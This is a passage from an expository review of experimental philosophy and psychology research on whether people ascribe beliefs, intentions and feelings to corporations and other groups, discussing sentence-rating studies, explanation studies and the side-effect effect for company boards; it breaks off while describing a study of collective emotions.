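# How people ascribe feelings and beliefs to corporations and other groups

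## What it means to ascribe a mind to a group

People describe organizations with much the same mental vocabulary they use for one another. Newspapers report what a company thinks, what a government wants and what a court believes, and readers easily understand. Psychologists and philosophers study whether people who talk this way really think of the organization as having a mind and, if so, what sort of mind. Much of the work belongs to experimental philosophy, in which philosophers use surveys and experiments to test claims about ordinary intuitions. The subject also matters in practice. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) points out that people blame and punish whole organizations, and that they interpret laws by looking for the intentions of a legislature.

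Some words for mental states apply to corporations more naturally than others. "Acme Corp. intends to release a product" would be an ordinary sentence in business news. "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" is also grammatical, but it sounds like a joke or a figure of speech, and a reader who took it seriously would want to know whose pain it was.

People more readily accept statements that a group believes, wants or intends something than statements that it feels something. The philosopher Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz were the first to have people rate such sentences, and Knobe describes this asymmetry in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*

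Researchers disagree about how much the word "feeling" affects how natural a sentence about a group sounds, and about what such ratings show. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, found that the word made no reliable difference, while a few words of context ("about the court's recent ruling") made a large one. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally take such sentences to be about the group's members. If so, the ratings reveal little about how people regard the group itself. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports experiments on intention and blame which suggest that people do ascribe mental states to the group itself.

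### Thoughts, feelings and the emotions between them

An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. The belief that profits will rise is about profits, and the intention to release a product is about the release. Beliefs, desires and intentions are all intentional states in this sense, which is broader than the everyday sense of "on purpose". A phenomenal state is a mental state that it feels like something to be in, such as being in pain or feeling joy. Philosophers call having any such state phenomenal consciousness.

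The phenomenal and intentional categories overlap. According to Reuter's review of the field, *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, philosophers have classed pains and moods as only phenomenal, and beliefs and mental calculations as only intentional, but some have argued that desires and sensory experiences are both. This complicates the case of companies. "Acme Corp. wants to change its corporate image" sounds natural, but a person who wants something often feels a pull toward it, and someone who accepts the sentence may have only the intentional part of wanting in mind.

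Emotions are the most awkward case. Reuter sets out several rival theories of them, on which sadness is a judgment that one has lost something, a feeling of the body being drained of energy, a perception of a value, or some combination of these. Regret similarly includes a judgment that a past choice was a mistake, and usually a pang as well. A board can record the judgment in its minutes, but it cannot feel the pang. Someone who thinks of regret mainly as the judgment therefore has no reason to deny that a company can feel regret in that sense.

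The early ratings may not separate the two parts as neatly as they first appear to. On a seven-point scale of naturalness, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1 and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8, according to Sytsma and Machery's summary in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. Only the first sentence says what the regret is about, so the gap could come from the word "feeling", the missing object, or both.

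Asking people directly whether a company is conscious would avoid some of this trouble, but experimenters can't do that because, as Reuter explains, English has no everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. "Consciousness" occurs about 21,000 times in a large corpus of contemporary American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and the word often just means being awake. In a database of conversations between children and their caregivers, Reuter found "hurt" 4,348 times and a word of the "conscious" family only once, from a nine-year-old reading a story. So researchers ask about pain, joy and regret separately and look for a pattern in the answers. They can only infer from this pattern that people have a general concept of consciousness, and that inference is contested.

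### The group and its members

A group agent is an organized group that people treat as one agent. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2018) gives corporations, courts, NGOs and states as examples. A group agent differs from the collection of its members, as Jenkins and colleagues illustrate with an example about debt. Acme Corp. may be financially sound even if all its employees and stockholders are in debt, and they may all be comfortably off even if the company is in debt.

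Groups seem able to hold beliefs that their members don't, just as they can owe debts that their members don't. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, describes a hiring committee of three people with four candidates. Two members rank Agnes first and one ranks Bethany first, while all three rank Caleb third. Caleb is the only candidate whom nobody ranks last, so after discussion they agree to present him as the best. It is then natural to say that the committee believes Caleb is the best candidate, though no member believes it. Pettigrew also describes a jury in which every juror is sure of the defendant's guilt because of evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible. The jurors set that evidence aside, as the judge instructs, and acquit. Pettigrew holds that the jury believes the defendant is innocent, even though every juror believes the defendant is guilty.

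Ordinary speakers apparently ascribe mental states to groups themselves, since in an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues people ascribed some mental states to a group while denying them to every member. A sceptic could apply a stricter standard and say that committees and juries announce things without believing them.

Psychologists call the degree to which observers see a collection of people as a single unit its entitativity. A string quartet has much more of it than strangers at a bus stop. Because entitativity depends on how a group looks to others, it doesn't always accompany group agency. Football supporters in matching scarves may look like one body even though they have no procedure for making decisions, while a holding company with a full set of procedures and no visible staff may hardly look like a group at all.

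### Three readings of one sentence

When someone says "The company regrets its decision" about a firm that closed a factory last year, the remark could mean at least three things.

On the literal group reading, the remark that a company regrets a closure ascribes regret to the company itself. It might be true because the firm's own review found the closure to be a mistake and the firm has begun to reverse it, whatever the employees privately think. On the distributive reading, which some authors call summative, the remark means that the members regret the closure, perhaps most of the staff or most of the directors who voted. People do use group names this way. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to agree that "The Sigma Chi fraternity got drunk" if each member got drunk in his role as a member. On the metonymic reading, the company's name stands for something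 linked to it, as "Downing Street" stands for the British government in one of Pettigrew's examples. The remark may then mean that the chief executive regrets the closure, or only that a spokesperson has expressed regret.

The distributive and metonymic readings are not sharply distinct. Pettigrew compares "Russia believed Rasputin was evil", said of 1916, with "Russia believed Germany's demands would be less severe", said of the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk in 1917. The first is naturally about Russians at large and the second about a handful of diplomats, and Pettigrew treats the choice of people in each case as a kind of metonymy. Metonymy also does not always settle what an ascription means. If "the company" stands for its board, the board is a group too, and a claim about its regret can be read in the same ways.

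Even a reading that is plainly about the members doesn't settle how many of them must agree or which of their beliefs count. Pettigrew thinks a majority of one among some 125 million Russians would hardly justify the sentence about Rasputin, and no fixed threshold suits every case. On the second question, Pettigrew imagines 100 people checking a batch of pencil sharpeners that must pass 100 safety tests. Each tester accepts the results of 99 tests but has failed to register one, a different one for each tester, so no tester believes that the batch is safe. Yet for each test, 99 of the 100 testers believe that the batch passed it. Pettigrew finds it correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe, which summarizes the testers' beliefs about the individual tests even though none of them believes it.

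The literal reading also needs a standard for when a group believes something, and Pettigrew discusses two that philosophers also apply to individuals. For a functionalist, a group believes something if it has states that relate to one another, and to what the group does, in the way that an agent's beliefs do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change plausibly qualifies, because its committees pass evidence and conclusions to further committees and finally into a report. For an interpretivist, a group believes something if ascribing the belief best explains and predicts the group's behaviour. By this standard, a university whose pay and promotion practices consistently undervalue women could believe that women's labour is worth less than men's, even if nobody who works there believes it. Neither standard, as Pettigrew states it, requires feeling, so a philosopher can consistently say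 that a company literally believes something and refuse to say that it is in pain.

Pettigrew thinks the ambiguity is harmful enough that speakers should stop ascribing beliefs to groups in many contexts, because hearers often lack the background knowledge to tell which meaning the speaker intended. Participants in an experiment have even less information, since they read a single sentence about an invented firm and can't ask a speaker what it means or look into the firm's history.

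### What people say, what they believe, and what is true

Three questions are easily confused in this literature: what people say about groups (including which sentences sound natural to them), what they believe about groups, and whether groups actually have minds.

What people say about groups does not settle what they believe about them. People can agree that a fraternity got drunk without believing that the organization itself has a body. Knobe (2011), in *Finding the Mind in the Body*, considers whether talk of corporate intentions is also only metaphor or loose talk, and offers brain imaging as evidence that matters are more complicated. Knobe is more confident about feelings, reporting that people regarded sentences such as "Acme Corporation is now experiencing great joy" as "completely wrong, sometimes laughably so" and concluding that people seem to think corporations cannot truly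 feel. However, the participants had rated how weird or natural the sentences sounded. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the experiment, the sentence about joy averaged 2.9 out of 7, which is closer to the middle of the scale than to the bottom. People clearly found the sentence odd, but concluding that they have a settled belief that companies have no feelings requires a further argument.

Inferring what groups are like from what people believe about them is an even larger step. List accepts that group agents exist and argues, tentatively, that they lack phenomenal consciousness. His argument draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information, and public agreement with his conclusion would not strengthen it. Philosophers do sometimes rely on common opinion, however. *What it might be like to be a group agent* describes the claim that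 collective entities can be conscious as more counterintuitive than the claim that they can be aware, and supports the latter partly by pointing out that people often talk of corporations being aware of economic conditions. Using the way people talk as evidence about minds needs a separate defence.

### How to read a seven-point rating

Much of the evidence consists of average ratings, which are fairly easy to interpret when they fall near one end of the scale, because most of the answers must then lie near that end too. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the first experiment, they asked 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh to rate ten sentences about Acme Corporation's mental states from 1 ("clearly weird") through 4 ("intermediate") to 7 ("clearly natural"). The sentence about intending to release a new product averaged 6.5, and the one about excruciating pain averaged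 1.6.

"Acme Corporation is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" averaged 4.0, which is much harder to interpret. The mean would be 4 if everyone circled 4, if half circled 2 and half circled 6, or if the answers spread evenly from 1 to 7. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers scatter around their mean, helps a little, since it would be 0 in the first case and 2 in the other two. Sytsma and Machery report 1.9 for this sentence, against 0.8 for the one about the new product. So the participants disagreed a good deal, but only a count of how many people circled each number could show whether they split into two opposed camps or scattered across the scale.

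These participants found the sentence about an urge less natural than the one about an intention and more natural than the one about pain. The urge sentence's mean of 4 doesn't show that people half believe in corporate urges, since a sentence can sound strange and be true. The sentences also differ in more than the mental state they mention. Another item in the same list, "Acme Corporation is now vividly imagining a purple square", averaged 1.6, as low as the sentence about pain, but it might sound peculiar about a person too. Arico therefore had participants rate "Sasha is now vividly imagining a purple square" as well as the same sentence about an art history department.

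## How people explain and judge what groups do

Besides collecting ratings of sentences, psychologists have studied how people describe, explain and judge the behaviour of groups. In these tasks, people readily treat groups as agents with aims and reasons. Most researchers accept this but disagree about how much of it reflects a belief about the group itself.

### Clusters of moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a square. Most viewers told a story in which the shapes had intentions and desires. In *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups* (1999), Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres replaced the single shapes with clusters of shapes. Viewers also described the clusters as having intentions, and clusters that moved in a structured way seemed as purposeful as single shapes. So people can see purpose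 in something that isn't a single solid body.

Viewers don't describe everything that moves as having intentions. Researchers now often use a set of 12 animations of two triangles. In some, the triangles bounce about without interacting, and in others they move together in a definite direction. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* reports that people's use of words for intentions varies with the type of movement.

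Even so, people can describe a triangle as if it had aims without believing that it has a mind. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2015), in *The automaticity of perceiving animacy*, discuss a task in which people steer a disc around randomly moving darts. When the darts point at the disc, people wrongly see them as chasing it. The researchers found that apparently goal-directed shapes affect people's movements even when the apparent goals are irrelevant to the task. The impression of purpose seems to arise automatically, much as a visual illusion does, and someone can have it while knowing that the darts have no goals. Bloom and Veres therefore showed that a cluster can trigger the same perceptual impression as a single object. We can infer little from their result about how people think of companies, which they mostly know through words and not by watching them move.

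### Reasons and background causes

Explanations give better evidence, because a person who explains an action has to decide what kind of thing caused it. In *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, Malle (2010) reviews research on how people explain the actions of individuals, then asks whether they explain the actions of groups in the same way.

When Malle and Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally, their answers had four main parts: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to act, and awareness of what one is doing. A further experiment found a fifth part, skill, which people look for when an action is difficult and the agent might have been lucky. People seem to share this concept without instruction. In another study, participants rated how intentional 20 behaviours were, and those who had received a definition agreed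 with one another no more than those who hadn't.

People explain intentional actions mainly by giving the agent's reasons. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had fixed her car" implies that Anne considered the repair and thought it a good reason to invite him. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" also explains something Kim chose, but it doesn't imply that Kim reasoned from her own laziness. Malle calls this a causal history explanation because it cites something that helped produce the agent's reasons. A speaker who gives a reason makes a stronger claim about what the agent was thinking. If people think that groups act intentionally, they should often explain what groups do by giving reasons.

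Matthew O'Laughlin and Malle (2002) tested this in three studies, reported in *How People Explain Actions Performed by Groups and Individuals*. Participants imagined a friend asking why someone did something and wrote down their answer. Each action had an individual and a group version, so some participants explained why Nina used drugs and others why "the High School Seniors" did. The researchers sorted the answers into reasons and causal histories. In the first study, reasons made up 71% of the explanations for individuals and 56% of those for groups.

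All the groups in that study were aggregates, whose members do the same thing separately, as when many New Yorkers happen to visit the same exhibition. O'Laughlin and Malle suspected that this was why people gave fewer reasons. Young people who don't vote may have dozens of different reasons, and mentioning a shared background is quicker than listing them all. But an art club that decides to visit the exhibition together is what Malle calls a jointly acting group, and its reasons should be as easy to cite as one person's.

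In the next study, which included both types of group, reasons made up 62% of explanations for aggregates, 71% for individuals and 81% for jointly acting groups. The order was the same in a follow-up (46%, 66% and 86%).

The researchers had not expected people to cite reasons more often when explaining the actions of jointly acting groups than those of individuals. Malle suggests that people may see an organized group as a "hyperagent", which acts on reasons even more than a person does. People recognize such groups by their deliberation, so the reasoning is easy to imagine, and an intention that has survived the members' disagreements may look especially strong. Malle finds the same way of talking in the Nuremberg indictments, in which Allied prosecutors described the defendants as conspirators with common "aims and purposes". However, Malle offered these explanations after the result was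 known, and reports a significance test only for the difference between aggregates and the other two kinds of agent, individuals and jointly acting groups.

The studies by O'Laughlin and Malle improve on sentence ratings because participants gave their own explanations instead of being asked to accept or reject a sentence about a group's mind. Participants also treated the two kinds of group differently, which they would be unlikely to do if they used mental vocabulary for any plural noun out of habit.

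However, the distributive reading also fits most of these results. If the art club went because it wanted to see the paintings, most of its members presumably wanted to see them too, so a participant who gives that reason may only be crediting the members with a shared desire. Reasons would then be easier to cite when the members share them, which is roughly what O'Laughlin and Malle found. The distributive reading does not so easily explain why participants gave more reasons for the actions of jointly acting groups than for those of individuals.

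Some philosophers suspect that people always speak metaphorically when they ascribe mental states to groups. Manuel Velasquez, who criticizes the idea that corporations bear moral responsibility, has claimed this about group intentions. Malle objects that Velasquez offers no evidence about what speakers mean, and cites pilot data from Arico and colleagues that suggest otherwise. On a scale from 1 ("figuratively true") to 7 ("literally true"), people gave "Some corporations want lower taxes" an average of 6.1. This is good evidence that people don't take this sentence metaphorically, but it doesn't show whose desire they had in mind. Someone who thinks that the owners of some corporations want lower taxes could also call the sentence literally true.

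Kyle Dillon and Malle timed students as they answered whether various actions were intentional, whether the students had detected what the agent was thinking, and whether the agent deserved praise or blame. Students answered about as quickly for groups as for individuals, although they judged the actions of aggregates intentional less often. The similar speeds don't rule out that people translate a claim about a club into claims about its members. One might expect translating to take longer, but with practice it could be very fast. Malle also describes the results as preliminary.

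### Harmful and helpful side effects

In Malle's model of blame, a person who notices that an agent has broken a norm asks whether the agent did so intentionally. If so, the person considers the agent's reasons, and if not, whether the agent should and could have prevented the outcome. Malle expects people to judge groups in the same way, but concedes that there is no direct evidence that they follow only these steps.

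Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect*, used a more indirect method. They tested whether the side-effect effect, an odd pattern in people's judgments of individuals that Knobe described in 2003, also appears with groups. Suppose someone starts a business programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment and not caring either way. If the programme harms the environment, people tend to say the person harmed it intentionally, but if it helps the environment, they tend to say the person did not help it intentionally. People are also readier to blame the person for the harm than to praise the person for the help.

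Michael and Szigeti made the agent a company's board. In their first story, the board says that it doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. Each participant read either the harmful or the helpful version and answered on a scale from 0 to 8. The table gives the mean answers and, in brackets, the share of participants who answered 5 or higher. Michael and Szigeti counted 4, the midpoint, as disagreement.

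| Story | Participants | Question | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board says it doesn't care | 65 | Intentional? | 7.5 (97%) | 1.3 (21%) |
| Board says it doesn't care | 75 | Blame or praise? | 7.2 (100%) | 3.5 (42%) |
| Every member opposed the programme | 102 | Intentional? | 6.9 (76%) | 3.8 (23%) |
| Every member opposed it, and the chairman announces it | 103 | Intentional? | 7.1 (78%) | 4.4 (31%) |
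| ACME Inc., with no people mentioned | 206 | Intentional? | 6.8 (87%) | 4.1 (44%) |
| ACME Inc., with no people mentioned | the same 206 | Blame or praise? | 7.1 (91%) | 4.1 (44%) |

The side-effect effect clearly appears for groups. It was largest in the first story, where ratings of intention for harm and help differed by about six points. The difference was about three points in the later stories, mostly because people were more willing to call the help intentional. Unlike the first story, the later ones don't quote the board as saying that it doesn't care, which probably explains much of the change.

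The board speaks as "we" in the first version of the story, so participants may have read "the board" distributively, as a handful of callous directors. Michael and Szigeti therefore changed the story so that every member personally opposes the programme and tries to prevent it, but the board adopts it anyway. About three-quarters of participants still said that the board harmed the environment intentionally. Adding a chairman who announces the decision, which gave participants an obvious individual to focus on, made little difference.

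In their largest experiment, they asked 411 participants about the board and its members separately. Participants read about a board of three named people who either supported or opposed the programme. In both versions, the decision followed from company policy. The opponents had to follow a procedure that left no room for their personal views.

Participants again rated the board's intention higher for harm (7.0) than for help (4.6), and gave the board more blame (7.5) than praise (4.9). The members' opposition lowered ratings of the board's intention only slightly, from 6.0 to 5.6 when averaged over harm and help, and had no reliable effect on blame or praise for the board. It lowered ratings of the members' own intention more, from 6.0 to 5.1. The difference between harm and help remained when Michael and Szigeti adjusted statistically for what each participant thought of the members. They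 conclude that people do not judge the board simply by adding up their views of its members.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Participants did not excuse the members who had opposed the programme, since 5.1 is still above the midpoint. So the earlier story, in which every member was opposed, probably did not convince readers that the members lacked intention. Many of the people who said that the board harmed the environment intentionally may have thought the same of its members. Michael and Szigeti reply that people can hold both views at once, and that their argument requires only that judgments of the board do not depend entirely on judgments of the members.

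The adjustment also considerably shrank the difference between harm and help. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, fell from 0.19 to 0.04 for judgments of the board's intention and from 0.25 to 0.11 for judgments of blame and praise. Much of the difference in how people judged the board was therefore associated with how they judged its members, though less so for blame and praise than for intention.

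The results of these experiments reflect more than a manner of speaking. Business English has no convention of saying that companies harm things on purpose and help them by accident, so participants were probably judging the board much as they judge a person. But researchers still disagree about what causes the side-effect effect in individuals. *The Group Knobe Effect* leaves open whether people's readiness to treat groups as agents comes from the meaning or use of words. If the side-effect effect comes from the word "intentionally", it might appear with any grammatical subject that can take the word, and would then reveal little about how people think of boards.

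This objection applies less to the results on blame, because the question about blame does not contain the word "intentionally". Participants who read about the harm also blamed the board (7.5) more than its three members (6.6). Still, a person can blame a board without thinking it has much of a mind. They may blame it just because it makes decisions and could have made a different one.

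## Sentence ratings: whether corporations can believe, want and feel

The experiments on boards dealt with intention and blame, not with feelings. Researchers who compare thoughts with feelings directly have mostly asked people how natural various sentences about companies sound. Many of these experiments repeat or try to correct those that Knobe and Prinz published in 2008.

### Knobe and Prinz's four studies

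Knobe and Prinz wanted to find out whether people with no training in philosophy have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Companies make a useful test case because they plan and decide much as people do but are physically nothing like them. Knobe and Prinz reasoned that people who credit a company with plans but not with pain must be distinguishing states that involve feeling from states that don't.

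They started with ordinary usage and, according to Reuter, found that phrases such as "Microsoft intends" and "Microsoft decides" are common, while phrases about Microsoft feeling happy or feeling pain do not occur. This fits the asymmetry, but it is weak evidence, since business journalists would have little reason to mention a company's happiness even if they believed it could be happy.

In the second study, participants rated the ten sentences about Acme Corp. on the seven-point scale from weird to natural. The five intentional sentences, about believing, intending, wanting, knowing and deciding, had averages between 5.2 and 6.6, and about 6.2 overall. The five phenomenal sentences, about joy, depression, pain, a sudden urge and imagining a purple square, had averages between 2.1 and 4.7, and about 3.1 overall. Later accounts differ on which sentence got which average (for "great joy",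 Sytsma and Machery give 4.7 and Reuter gives 3.7), but this doesn't affect the ranges.

The gap is large, but the two sets of sentences differ in subject matter as well as in the kind of mental state. The intentional sentences are all about business: profits, products, marketing, the company's image and its competitors. The only phenomenal sentence about business describes a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising. Knobe and Prinz were surprised at how well it scored, and when Sytsma and Machery repeated the study, its rating was more than a point above that of the sentence about joy. Participants may have been partly rating how well each sentence would fit into business news.

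In their third study, Knobe and Prinz described a chair enchanted by a sorceress, which thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly. They asked whether the chair can feel happy or sad, and the answers averaged 5.6 out of 7. Answers to the same question about Acme averaged 1.8. A chair looks no more like a human being than a company does, so Knobe and Prinz concluded that people ascribe feelings to some things without a human body. They suggested that people may deny feelings specifically to agents made up of other agents.

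The question about happiness and sadness is more direct than the ratings of naturalness because it is about what Acme can feel, not how a sentence sounds. The average of 1.8 is therefore better evidence that people deny feelings to companies. However, it comes from only one question about one company, and participants had no story in which Acme had anything to be happy or sad about.

Knobe and Prinz's fourth study tested why "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" sounds wrong. People might think that a company cannot be upset at all, or that it can be upset but cannot feel anything. If the second explanation is right, they should accept the sentence without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3 and "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" only 1.9, a gap about as large as the one for regret. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to say that a company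 is upset or has regrets, and object only to saying that it feels upset or feels regret.

### What companies cannot do

Sytsma and Machery proposed a simpler explanation in 2009. People may think of joy partly in terms of what joyful creatures do, such as smiling, laughing or wagging their tails, and a company can do none of this. If so, even someone with no concept of phenomenal consciousness would find it odd to say that Acme is experiencing great joy. This problem, the behavioural confound, arises because companies differ from people in their behaviour and internal workings as well as in what they are made of. Knobe and Prinz's ratings cannot show which of these differences people had in mind.

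To see how much behaviour matters, Sytsma and Machery had 22 students rate sentences about things companies or individuals do. The students found "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" natural (6.7), but not "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" (1.2). Another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's ten sentences. The table gives the means for each set of five.

| Sentences about Acme | Students | Range of means | Overall average |
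|---|---|---|---|
| What companies do (suing, building, hiring) | 22 | 6.2 to 6.7 | 6.5 |
| What only individuals do (eating, napping, walking a dog) | 22 | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Intentional states | 51 | 5.6 to 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Phenomenal states | 51 | 1.6 to 4.0 | 2.4 |

The asymmetry reappeared, with a gap of 3.6 points between intentional and phenomenal sentences. The gap between the two kinds of behaviour was larger, at 4.9 points, even though people can judge that companies don't eat burritos without having a concept of consciousness.

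Knobe and Prinz had anticipated part of this objection. They imagined a department at Microsoft that monitors cash flow and warns the other departments when money runs short. The other departments then stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Knobe and Prinz argued that this state has much the same causes and effects as depression. They concluded that a company can do what depression requires, so people must have some other reason for denying that it feels depressed.

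Sytsma and Machery reply that a company could work this way, but that people who read a single sentence about Acme probably don't imagine that it does. They also doubt that people think of depression so abstractly. People may instead think of lost sleep, changes in appetite and persistent headaches, none of which a company can have. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" averaged 2.0, almost the same as "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" at 1.9.

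Research on pain gives this reply some support. In an experiment that Reuter describes, participants read about soldiers who are badly wounded but say that they feel no pain until the battle is over. About 70% chose the answer that such a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. Reuter and Sytsma conclude from this and similar results that most people think of pain as something located in a part of the body rather than as a conscious state. Other researchers object that people's answers depend heavily on context, or that the everyday word "pain" has more than one meaning. But if many people do think of pain as bodily, they have a reason to reject a sentence about Acme's pain whether or not they think Acme is conscious.

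Arico finds the appeal to behaviour somewhat mysterious, because a difference between companies and people doesn't explain why one kind of sentence about companies should sound better than another. A fairly good answer is that people expect different behaviour from different mental states, and a company can do what they expect of someone who intends to release a product but not what they expect of someone in pain. Sytsma and Machery showed that people give low ratings to sentences about things a company cannot do, but they did not test whether, for example, people give low ratings to sentences about corporate joy because a company cannot laugh.

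The behavioural confound is a serious problem for Knobe and Prinz's claim that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. It is less of a problem for the claim that people deny feelings to companies, since someone who thinks Acme can't be joyful because it can't laugh still thinks it can't be joyful. But the reason matters for predicting how people would judge other organizations, because people who go by behaviour might well attribute feelings to an organization that behaved in the right way.

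### The word "feeling"

Knobe and Prinz's fourth study avoids the behavioural confound because every sentence is about the same company. But, as with the two sentences about regret, only the versions without "feeling" specify what the emotion is about, so the paired sentences differ by more than that one word.

Sytsma and Machery therefore moved this information to the other sentence in each pair. Some of their 51 students rated "Acme Corporation is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" and "Acme Corporation is feeling regret about its recent decision", and the others rated "Acme Corporation is upset" and "Acme Corporation regrets". This time the sentences with "feeling" got slightly higher ratings, 3.9 against 3.0 for being upset and 3.9 against 3.2 for regret. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.059 and p = 0.15), so the reversal could be due to chance.

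The new sentences are not minimal pairs either, since they differ in two ways. If the word "feeling" makes a sentence sound worse and mentioning the court's ruling makes it sound better, the two effects could cancel out. "Acme Corporation regrets" is also barely a complete sentence, which must have lowered its rating.

Together the experiments cover all four possible combinations, two each. In the table, Knobe and Prinz's means are marked 2008 and Sytsma and Machery's 2009.

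| Wording | Without saying what it is about | Saying what it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Acme "is feeling regret" | 2.8 (2008) | 3.9 (2009) |
| Acme "regrets" | 3.2 (2009) | 6.1 (2008) |
| Acme "is feeling upset" | 1.9 (2008) | 3.9 (2009) |
| Acme "is upset" | 3.0 (2009) | 5.3 (2008) |

On these figures, saying what the emotion is about raises ratings by about two points on average, and leaving out "feeling" raises them by about 1.3. So the word may matter after all, though less than saying what the emotion is about. The Pittsburgh students generally gave phenomenal sentences lower ratings than Knobe and Prinz's participants did, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because each average includes one figure from each group and a constant difference between the groups would cancel out. Still, testing all four combinations on the same people would give much better evidence than comparing experiments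 with different participants.

Sytsma and Machery tested one pair of sentences that differed only in the word "feeling". They had 48 students read about John, a stockbroker who tells investors that depression is a drop in activity after a setback, which allows time to reflect on mistakes. John says that Acme is in this state and describes how its departments stopped work after a cash-flow warning, a detail borrowed from Knobe and Prinz's story about Microsoft. In the version some students read, John concludes that "Acme Corporation is depressed". In the other version, he concludes that "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed". The ratings averaged 4.1 for the first sentence and 4.0 for the second.

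With about 24 students per version, the margin of error for that difference is roughly 0.9 points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a three-point penalty for "feeling", at least in this story, but could easily have missed a half-point one.

Both averages were close to the middle of the scale, even though John had explained exactly how a company could be depressed. Sytsma and Machery suspect that the students thought John was redefining the word and differed in how willing they were to accept the new meaning. But "depressed" also has an ordinary economic meaning, as in a depressed market, so some students may not have been thinking of a mental state.

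### Arico's three-way comparison

In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico separately varied whether a sentence was about a group or an individual, whether it contained a word such as "feeling", and whether it included context. He wrote 12 sets of eight sentences. In one set, either McDonald's or a man called Donald "is upset" or "is feeling upset", with or without the words "about the court's recent ruling". Judging by the reported statistics, 29 people rated sentences about groups, 32 rated sentences about individuals, and everyone rated sentences of all four wordings.

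Arico reports the results mainly as t values. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. With samples of this size, researchers usually attribute values between about −2 and 2 to chance. The number in brackets here is one less than the number of people.

| Comparison | Who was rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
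| With and without context, all sentences | Groups | t(28) = 4.92 |
| With and without context, sentences with "feeling" | Groups | t(28) = 3.39 |
| With and without context, sentences without "feeling" | Groups | t(28) = 4.37 |
| With and without context, all sentences | Individuals | t(31) = −0.14 |
| With and without "feeling", context given | Both | t(60) = 0.63 |
| With and without "feeling", no context | Both | t(60) = 1.29 |

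Context made sentences about groups sound considerably more natural but made no difference to sentences about individuals. The word "feeling" had no reliable effect. People found the sentences about groups stranger overall, but Reuter attributes this mainly to the versions without context. People found it much stranger to say that McDonald's was upset than that Donald was upset.

This is better evidence about the word "feeling" than the comparison between the two earlier experiments, because Arico tested every combination in one study. With 61 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but it would very likely have detected a difference of three points.

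The reason context helps is less clear. Some of the short sentences are incomplete ("The Art History Department is now strongly considering"), but so are the matching sentences about individuals, and context didn't improve their ratings overall. Sentences such as "Donald is upset" may already sound so natural that context can't improve them much. Readers have more to work out in a sentence about a group, and a few extra words could help in several ways.

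Context may draw attention to the judgment contained in an emotion, such as disapproval of a court ruling, and people readily ascribe such judgments to companies. But the added words specify what the state is about or aimed at in only seven of Arico's 12 sets. In the other five they give just a cause or an occasion, as in "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl". Specifying what a state is about also isn't always enough for a high rating, since Acme's imagining a purple square was rated very low.

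Context might also help readers think of members who have the feeling, such as players after a victory. Arico prefers the explanation that some contexts lead people to treat a group as the sort of thing that has mental states, but he accepts that people may instead use "feeling proud" more loosely when a team has just won. In that case, a high rating doesn't mean that they think the team has feelings of its own.

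The experiment's main limitation is that it hardly tests the contrast between feelings and beliefs. Following earlier researchers, Arico classed a sentence as phenomenal if it contained a word such as "feeling" or "experiencing", and as nonphenomenal otherwise. The nonphenomenal sentences therefore include "The battalion is in excruciating pain", "Jamba Juice had great joy" and "Cisco Systems is exhausted". No sentence in the experiment ascribes a belief, an intention or a decision. The result shows that being in pain and feeling pain sound about equally natural, as one would expect if people think that anyone in pain feels it. Arico discusses this objection, which the philosopher Uriah Kriegel had raised, and has his own doubts about classing sentences by the word "feeling".

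When researchers corrected Knobe and Prinz's designs, only the difference between sentences with and without "feeling" disappeared. Sytsma and Machery's students still rated believing and intending far above joy and pain. Some later summaries overlook this limitation. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, writes that the corrections eliminated the difference between phenomenal and non-phenomenal states.

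Reuter mentions a study of everyday and expert writing, by Díaz and Reuter, in which people distinguished between being angry, happy or sad and feeling that way. Speakers may well notice this difference and still find that it hardly affects how odd a sentence about McDonald's sounds.

### Emotions in a fuller story

If a few words of context make a group's emotions sound more natural, a whole story might do so even more. Wu, Houlihan and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Emotions*, recruited 150 people online and told them about either a lawyer or a law firm that buys very broad patents cheaply and uses them to demand money from small organizations. Each participant then read six of 15 continuations, each meant to suggest a particular emotion. In the one about guilt, the former head of a small charity writes that the lawsuit forced the charity to close, and the lawyer or firm stops making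 new claims and starts donating to food banks and homeless shelters.

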